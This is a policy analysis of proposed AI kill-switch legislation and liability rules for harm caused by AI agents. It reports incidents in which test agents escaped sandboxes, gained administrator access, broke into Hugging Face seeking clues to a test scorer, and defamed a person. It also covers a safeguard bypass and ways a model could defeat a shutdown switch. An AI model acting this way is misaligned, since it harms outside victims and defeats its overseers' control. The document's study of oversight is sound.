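OpenAI twice halted some of its own work in 2026 without a legal order. Immediately after the July attack, it stopped its frontier models on research computers from running code or using tools with possible internet access. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each kind of work separately, much as the bill's graduated measures would require.

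In August, OpenAI announced a wider slowdown. It had suspended reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and had put its largest planned run of this kind on hold. The company had early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in OpenAI's safety policy. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber risks.

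The second pause came in September, when OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reported that training had resumed by late October. In late September OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

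OpenAI also had its strongest models attack its new defences. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists what they found, including ways to escape hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. It is much better for OpenAI to find these weaknesses itself, but the results suggest that even carefully built containment may have gaps, and that developers will still need a way to stop their models.

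These pauses show that a leading developer can stop expensive work and survive, but not that others would do the same or that OpenAI would do it again if a rival were about to overtake it. The company decided when to stop, what to stop and when it was safe to resume. In its safety policy, it promises to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has set suitable standards for safeguards, but Fortune (2026) points out that the policy is a voluntary commitment.

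The Kill Switch Act would probably let companies decide whether to pause training. "We don’t slow down how they build their models," Lieu said of the bill in August. A legislature that wanted to require pauses would need a separate power, such as the one Amodei proposes for blocking risky training.

### Customers who depend on the model

A shutdown can itself cause harm. Suppose a hospital uses a model to sort incoming test results so that doctors see the most urgent first. If the model stops at night, results will keep arriving unsorted, and the night shift may be too small to sort them by hand. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* raises this concern for businesses in general, and CyberScoop raises it especially for banks, power grids and water systems.

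CISA would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing its rules. The bill doesn't expressly repeat this requirement for emergency orders, where it matters most. DHS should have to ask who depends on the model before giving an order, or immediately afterwards if people are in danger.

Slowing a model may not help the hospital much. If the developer cut everyone's use by 90%, the hospital would lose nine of every ten requests, the same share as a student asking for help with an essay. It would be better to let essential services register in advance and keep their access longest, unless the danger came from their own systems. An earlier version of the model could also take over if it didn't share the fault.

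Hospitals and power companies also need their own plans for losing a model, because a model can fail without any government order. If they can't function for a day without one company's model, they have a problem whether or not Congress passes this bill. Their regulators could require them to practise working without it once a year, as many hospitals already do for power cuts.

### A target for attackers

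CyberScoop compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, which the NSA developed in 1993 to encrypt phone calls while giving the government a way to listen in. In 1994 researchers found a serious flaw in the chip's access mechanism. CyberScoop argues that a kill switch is likewise a deliberate weakness that attackers would eventually exploit.

The comparison is only partly fair. As CyberScoop concedes, the Clipper Chip threatened the secrecy of people's messages, while a kill switch threatens the availability of a service. Also, under the bill, DHS would send an order, and the company's staff would carry it out with the company's own controls. The bill doesn't give the government its own switch or require one in customers' equipment. Any developer that runs a model on its own servers must already have some way to turn it off.

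The risk grows when a company gathers those controls in one place to act quickly. Control Room refuses all requests if it breaks down or someone tampers with it. That is the right choice for research, because an attacker who disables it only delays some experiments. If a public service worked the same way, one successful attack could cut off everyone who uses it, including hospitals. A public service should require two people to approve a full shutdown, and a fault in the stop mechanism should not trigger one automatically. Companies also need a secure way to check that an order comes from DHS, because forging a convincing order would be easier than breaking into their computers.

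Attackers might include the model itself. In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, so a shutdown switch there might not have worked for long. The controls should run on separate machines that no model can reach, and outside testers should regularly try to break them. CyberScoop's preferred remedies include mandatory testing of this kind.

### Political abuse

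The events of June 2026 show how much power the government already has. On 12 June the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The method let them use the model to find software weaknesses and demonstrate how to exploit them.

The department barred only foreign nationals from using the models. But Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The models returned on 1 July, after the department lifted the controls. Before giving a limited order, a regulator should find out whether the company can carry it out as written.

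Beier and MacCarthy describe this as the government imposing a "kill switch" through arbitrary letters. They want Congress to set standards for export controls that would, at least at first, cover only clearly describable and measurable "material" risks from cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. An administration would then have no lawful ground to act against a model because it disliked the model's answers about an election.

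Their proposal limits the reasons for an order but doesn't set out a procedure. The Kill Switch Act provides deadlines, a report to Congress and access to a court, but its definition of loss of control is loose enough to fit many ordinary faults. A good statute would combine a narrow list of dangers with a quick procedure. It would also require DHS to publish its reasons for an order within a few days, leaving out details that could help an attacker. DHS would be forbidden to consider the political content of a model's output.

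As introduced, the bill leaves the export-control power untouched, so an administration that couldn't satisfy a judge under the new law could use that power instead. Even a well-drafted Act would achieve little if the government could bypass it. Congress should make the new procedure the only way to cut off a model's American users on safety grounds, and put similar limits on orders affecting customers abroad.

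Foreign customers have reason to want those limits. CyberScoop questions whether any foreign government would rely on American agents if Washington could have them switched off. In June, Washington cut off foreign users without a kill-switch law, and foreign governments had no public rule they could use to judge when that might happen again.

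## Assigning liability for harm

A shutdown can stop an AI system from doing more harm, but liability rules decide who pays for the harm already done. They also give companies a financial reason to be careful beforehand. The Trump administration prefers them to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed when creators are "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

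Bessent and David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new regulation. But Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that courts have set few precedents on who pays when an agent causes harm, or on how careful its developer has to be.

### What someone has to prove

Negligence law makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Product liability makes a manufacturer or seller pay when a defective product injures someone. Strict liability makes a party pay for harm caused by its activity no matter how careful it was, as American law does for blasting with explosives. Criminal liability lets the state punish a forbidden act, usually only if the offender had a guilty state of mind.

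Suppose an agent breaks into a hospital's computers and switches off the patient monitors, and a patient is injured before anyone notices. The table shows what it would take to hold the agent's developer liable.

| Rule | What someone must prove | Main difficulty when an agent did it |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer owed the patient a duty of care and broke it, which caused a foreseeable injury | Showing which precautions were reasonable and that they would have worked |
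| Product liability | The agent is a product, it was defective, and the defect caused the injury | Courts disagree on whether software is a product |
| Strict liability | The developer's agent caused the injury | Tracing the agent |
| Criminal liability | Beyond reasonable doubt, the developer committed the offence with the required state of mind | Perhaps nobody intended the break-in |

Under the first three rules, the patient has to prove the case. A prosecutor brings a criminal case, and the patient may receive no money even if the defendant is convicted.

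In 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would settle whether AI systems are products by classifying them as such, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, published by Senator Hawley's office. But product liability generally covers only what a company sells or otherwise supplies. OpenAI never supplied anyone with the research model behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face, so product law would probably not cover that attack.

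### Foreseeability and causation

Courts often judge reasonable care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. If a $50,000 check removes a 1% chance of $10 million in damage, it prevents $100,000 in damage on average, and skipping it looks careless. This comparison is hard to make for a new model, because nobody knows whether the chance is 1% or 0.01%.

A careless developer is liable only for harm it should have foreseen. OpenAI could argue that nobody would have predicted an attack on Hugging Face to find clues about a test's scorer. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that a defendant has to foresee only the kind of harm, not the precise way it happens. It adds that deployers should expect unauthorised acts by agents now that such incidents have been published. This argument is persuasive for any break-in since July, but it won't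 help the first victim of a new kind of harm.

Causation may be harder to prove than foreseeability. A claimant normally has to show that the defendant's carelessness more likely than not caused the harm. Investigators can re-run a model many times, as Anthropic did, and count how often it misbehaves. Suppose an agent attacks an outside company in 30% of runs without a certain safeguard and in 20% with it. The safeguard would have prevented a third of the attacks, so there is about a 33% chance that its absence caused any particular one. Every victim would lose in court, although the developer's carelessness harmed a third of them. If the safeguard cut the rate to 10% instead, the chance would be 67% and every victim would win full compensation.

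Some American courts avoid this all-or-nothing result in medical cases by compensating patients for a lost chance of recovery. A legislature could adopt the same approach for AI, so that each victim in the first example would receive a third of their loss. The developer would have to keep the model and its records, or nobody could estimate the rates.

### Why hacking law fits badly

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes people who access a computer without authorisation. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). That is fairly easy to prove if a criminal sends an agent to break into a bank, but nobody at OpenAI told the test agents to attack Hugging Face.

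Paul Ohm told senators on 30 September that the published reports would read like a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". But while a court can infer what an employee intended, it has no settled way to attribute intent to software. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not rely on the CFAA in its current form for these cases.

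Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon Law, disagrees. He thinks only the first company to have such an incident could say it didn't know what its agents might do. But knowing that agents sometimes break out is different from knowing that one is inside a particular company's servers. Kajunju's argument supports a charge of recklessness (ignoring a known, serious risk) better than a charge of intentional access.

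### Hawley's bill

In September, Hawley planned to make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and to clarify that criminal penalties apply to hacking by an agent. On 1 October, he and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It is unclear whether they have formally introduced it. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that they had, but Hawley's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, used only the word "announced", and LaCasse reported plans to introduce it. Either way, the bill would lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January.

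According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Operators would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of it. Both state attorneys general and the federal government could prosecute. Murphy said executives might go to prison.

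The developer's offence, as 葉 describes it, is closer to negligence than to the "reckless design" Hawley promised, because "should have known" covers a developer that never noticed the danger. In practice every leading developer tests its models for hacking ability, so a trial would mostly be about whether its precautions were reasonable. For the July incident, a jury would have to decide whether OpenAI's sandbox was good enough for models whose safeguards the company had deliberately lowered. That is a fair question in a suit for compensation, but Congress should keep prison for people who knew about the danger and went ahead anyway.

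### Ohm's and Trahan's proposals

Ohm would start with the existing law he described to the senators, namely state tort law and the FTC's power over unfair practices. The FTC can order a company to change its practices but usually can't fine it for a first offence of this kind, and victims often get nothing from the FTC's cases.

He also asked Congress to make developers and deployers strictly liable when an AI-related cyber incident kills or seriously injures someone, and to create a right to sue them under the CFAA for losses from an agent's attack, LaCasse reports. Victims of hacking offences can already sue under that Act, so the new right would add little unless it also removed the need to prove intent. Hugging Face would have to rely on this right rather than strict liability, because nobody was physically hurt in July.

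In October, Representative Lori Trahan published a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. A victim would not need to show which precaution the developer failed to take, which is hard when the company holds the evidence.

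The argument for strict liability is strongest when a developer's own tests cause the harm. The developer chooses the test, controls the environment and benefits from it, while the outsiders who are harmed never agreed to the risk. The same reasoning explains why blasting with explosives is subject to strict liability. The argument is weaker for a commercially available model, because the deployer may have caused the harm by connecting the model to the wrong tools.

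### Treating an agent like an employee

Agency law, the body of rules for people who act on behalf of others, offers another way to assign responsibility. An employer is generally liable for the wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it forbade them. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) uses agency law and the economics of delegation to analyse AI. AI agents raise the same problems as human ones: the agent knows things its user doesn't, has discretion over how to reach a goal, may not serve the user loyally and may pass work to other agents. Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website but doesn't say which methods are off limits.

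The analogy has limits. In law, an agent must agree to act for someone else. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a standard American legal reference work, treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them. Kolt warns that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may fail with agents that work very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. An employer can threaten a dishonest bookkeeper with dismissal or prosecution, but those threats have little effect on software, so the law has to put pressure on the people behind it.

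A legislature could borrow the employer's rule without treating software as a person. Whoever sets an agent to work would pay for the wrongs it commits while doing that work. A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in 2024 when, as Blycha and colleagues note, it rejected Air Canada's argument that the airline's chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

### California's suit against OpenAI

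On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the state court in San Francisco. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC and rests on two state laws. One prohibits unfair, unlawful or deceptive business practices, and the other lets public officials act against a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares.

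Bonta calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, deliberately left off the protections it puts on its public products, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI had also told the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure sandboxes. Bonta says this was misleading because the company broke its own internal policies.

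Bonta lists similar attacks discovered later, including on foreign government databases that hold health information. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. The state still has to prove all of these allegations.

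OpenAI said publicly that it took the problem seriously and would keep working with Bonta's office, but that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI laboratory has found, as Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. Anthropic's and Meta's incidents support OpenAI's point that other laboratories share the problem, but that is not necessarily a defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios that could have warned them of a storm, although most tugs had none. The judge wrote that an entire industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution.

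The deception claim looks easier to prove, because the court can compare OpenAI's statements with its records. For the nuisance claim, Bonta has to persuade the court that attacks on particular companies endangered the public at large. California has won a nuisance claim before, in a suit that ten of its cities and counties brought against former makers of lead paint. The companies agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million.

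Barmann writes that the state wants monetary damages, but the complaint's title instead lists civil penalties, which go to public funds and would not compensate Hugging Face. The business-practices law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends heavily on how the court counts violations. The maximum would be $1.75 million if each of the roughly 700 attacking agents counted as one violation, or $2.5 billion if OpenAI had misled a million Californians and each counted separately. The order Bonta wants against unsafe testing could matter more than either sum. The case has just begun, and a defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint.

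### The suit to halt frontier development

Four days before Bonta sued, Public Citizen and other non-profit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). The groups also rely on California's law against unfair business practices, and they cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

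This suit will be much harder to win. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the practice. California's supreme court accepted in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes meet this test by spending staff time on fighting a practice, but the groups would still have to convince a judge that developing frontier models is itself unfair. An executive's warning shows that the company knew of a danger, but not that the research is unlawful, and judges are likely to say that the legislature should decide whether to halt a whole industry.

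### Europe's revised product rules

The EU has chosen a form of strict liability for products. Its revised Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that go on sale after that date. A claimant has to prove a defect, an injury and the link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness. Blycha and colleagues point out that courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when they judge whether it is defective.

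Under the directive, a court can also order a defendant company to disclose evidence that only it has, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or its role in the injury is likely. This would help a companion-app user with a medically recognised psychological injury.

But only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of data they don't use for work at all. Hugging Face couldn't claim because it is a company, nor could a person whose reputation an agent had damaged. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier but withdrew it in 2025, so such claims still depend on each country's law.

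### Three cases

The table shows how fault and strict liability apply to a user who orders a break-in, the post about Scott Shambaugh and the July attack.

| Case | Who pays under fault | Who pays under strict liability | Can the victim find them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user tells an agent to break into a rival's web shop | The user; the developer too if it was careless | The user; the developer too, unless the law excludes deliberate misuse | Often, through the developer's account records; rarely if the user runs an open-weight model at home |
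| A hobbyist's agent defames someone | The hobbyist, if careless or worse | The hobbyist, but the US Constitution limits such a rule | Only if a website's records lead to a real name |
| A developer's test agents break into a company | The developer, if careless; perhaps the testing firm | The developer | Yes, if the company notices or the developer owns up |

In the first case the user has also committed a crime. Making the developer pay whenever someone misuses its model would push it to refuse requests from security professionals too, as happened to Hugging Face's engineers. The developer should pay if it ignored an openly criminal request or repeated warnings about the account.

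Shambaugh would have to prove that the post contained false statements of fact, since calling someone prejudiced may count as opinion. He would also have to show fault, because the US Supreme Court ruled in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) that states may not impose liability for defamation without it. Later decisions leave some room for exceptions when the subject is of no public concern, but a dispute over AI in public software probably concerns the public. An American legislature therefore can't make every operator strictly liable for what an agent publishes. It could say that operators are careless if they let an agent publish about real people and don't read its posts. If Shambaugh were a public figure, he would have to prove that the operator knew the post was false or seriously doubted it, which is nearly impossible if the operator never read it.

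GitHub, which hosted the blog, is probably not liable, because a federal law known as Section 230 generally protects websites from being held responsible for what others post. Shambaugh could sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order GitHub to hand over the account's details, but those might lead only to a disposable email address.

Hugging Face knows whom to sue and has good evidence of carelessness, since OpenAI staff had noticed forbidden internet access in May and the tests resumed after the failure of 4 July. It may still be unable to recover its losses, because American courts often refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, such as the cost of investigating an intrusion, when nobody was injured and no property was damaged. A strict liability statute would have to cover those costs expressly. Where a testing firm shares the blame, as Irregular did in Anthropic's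 case, the developer could pay the victim first and then recover the firm's share.

### Defendants who can't pay

Liability deters a company only up to the value of what it owns. Suppose a firm with $50 million in assets runs a 1% risk of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected damage is $10 million, but the firm can lose at most $50 million, so its expected loss is only $500,000. It has no financial reason to spend $1 million on a precaution that would remove the risk. Strict liability doesn't change that, and a hobbyist has even less to lose. Character.AI's bankruptcy shows that even a company that was once very valuable may have little left.

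Compulsory insurance is the usual way to ensure that victims are compensated. Most places require drivers to carry it because many couldn't pay for a serious accident. An insurer also has a reason to inspect a developer's sandbox and charge more if it is insecure. But insurers need data on past losses to set a price, and there are few so far. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability would discourage the use of agents if there were no way to manage and insure the exposure. They want a public registry that ties each agent to a legally responsible person. This would help both insurers and victims, though anyone trying to avoid being identified would not register.

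Nuclear power offers a US precedent for handling very large risks. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each reactor operator buys private insurance, and all operators must contribute if the damages from an accident exceed that coverage. Together the two layers provide about $16 billion. Frontier AI developers could form a similar pool, which would give each a reason to report a careless rival. However, the Act caps what the industry pays, which shifts losses above the cap to victims or taxpayers.

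Developers would like a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability if they follow an approved standard. Ohio has offered one since 2018 to companies that follow a recognised cybersecurity framework and then suffer a data breach. A safe harbour encourages small firms to adopt good practice and makes clear what will count as enough. But the standards for frontier AI are immature, and AI companies help to write them. A developer that passes an independent audit could therefore be protected from punitive damages, which are awarded as punishment on top of compensation, but should still compensate the people it harms.

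### Pressure on open-weight developers

Open-weight developers can't control downloaded copies of their models. If they had to pay for everything people did with those copies, universities and small companies would probably stop publishing. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that these models strengthen defence and transparency. Hawley's bill could have much the same effect as a ban if a court decided that a safeguard that users can remove is never a reasonable precaution.

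A complete exemption would go too far, since a developer could escape liability by giving its model away. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software only when nobody develops or supplies it commercially, and a business that builds such software into its own product is liable for that product. A legislature could make developers of the most capable models liable if they publish the weights without first testing the model with its safeguards removed.

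Many open-weight models come from China, where an American judgment is hard to enforce. According to congress.wiki, the AI LEAD Act would require foreign AI providers to register. This could give victims someone to sue if the provider does business in the United States, but not if it only posts its model online.

### Harm too large to compensate

Compensation for the worst disasters would come too late, and no defendant could afford it. If an attack killed 100,000 people and courts awarded $10 million for each death, the damages would total $1 trillion. Once damages exceed everything a company owns, a disaster twice as bad would cost it nothing more. Liability therefore can't replace testing before release or the power to stop a dangerous model.

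Liability can still make small failures expensive enough to act as warnings. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposed that courts award punitive damages when an AI system causes modest harm that could easily have been catastrophic. The July attack is close to the kind of case he described. But the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the actual loss, and that they may not punish a defendant for harm to people outside the case. If Hugging Face's loss were $1 million, the award would probably stop at $9 million, which OpenAI could easily pay.

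Congress could instead require developers to pay a fixed sum for each computer their agents enter without permission. The computer's owner would receive the money whether or not they could prove a loss. Copyright law already works this way for many infringements. At $100,000 a server, a developer whose agents broke into 50 servers would owe $5 million, even if the agents took nothing.
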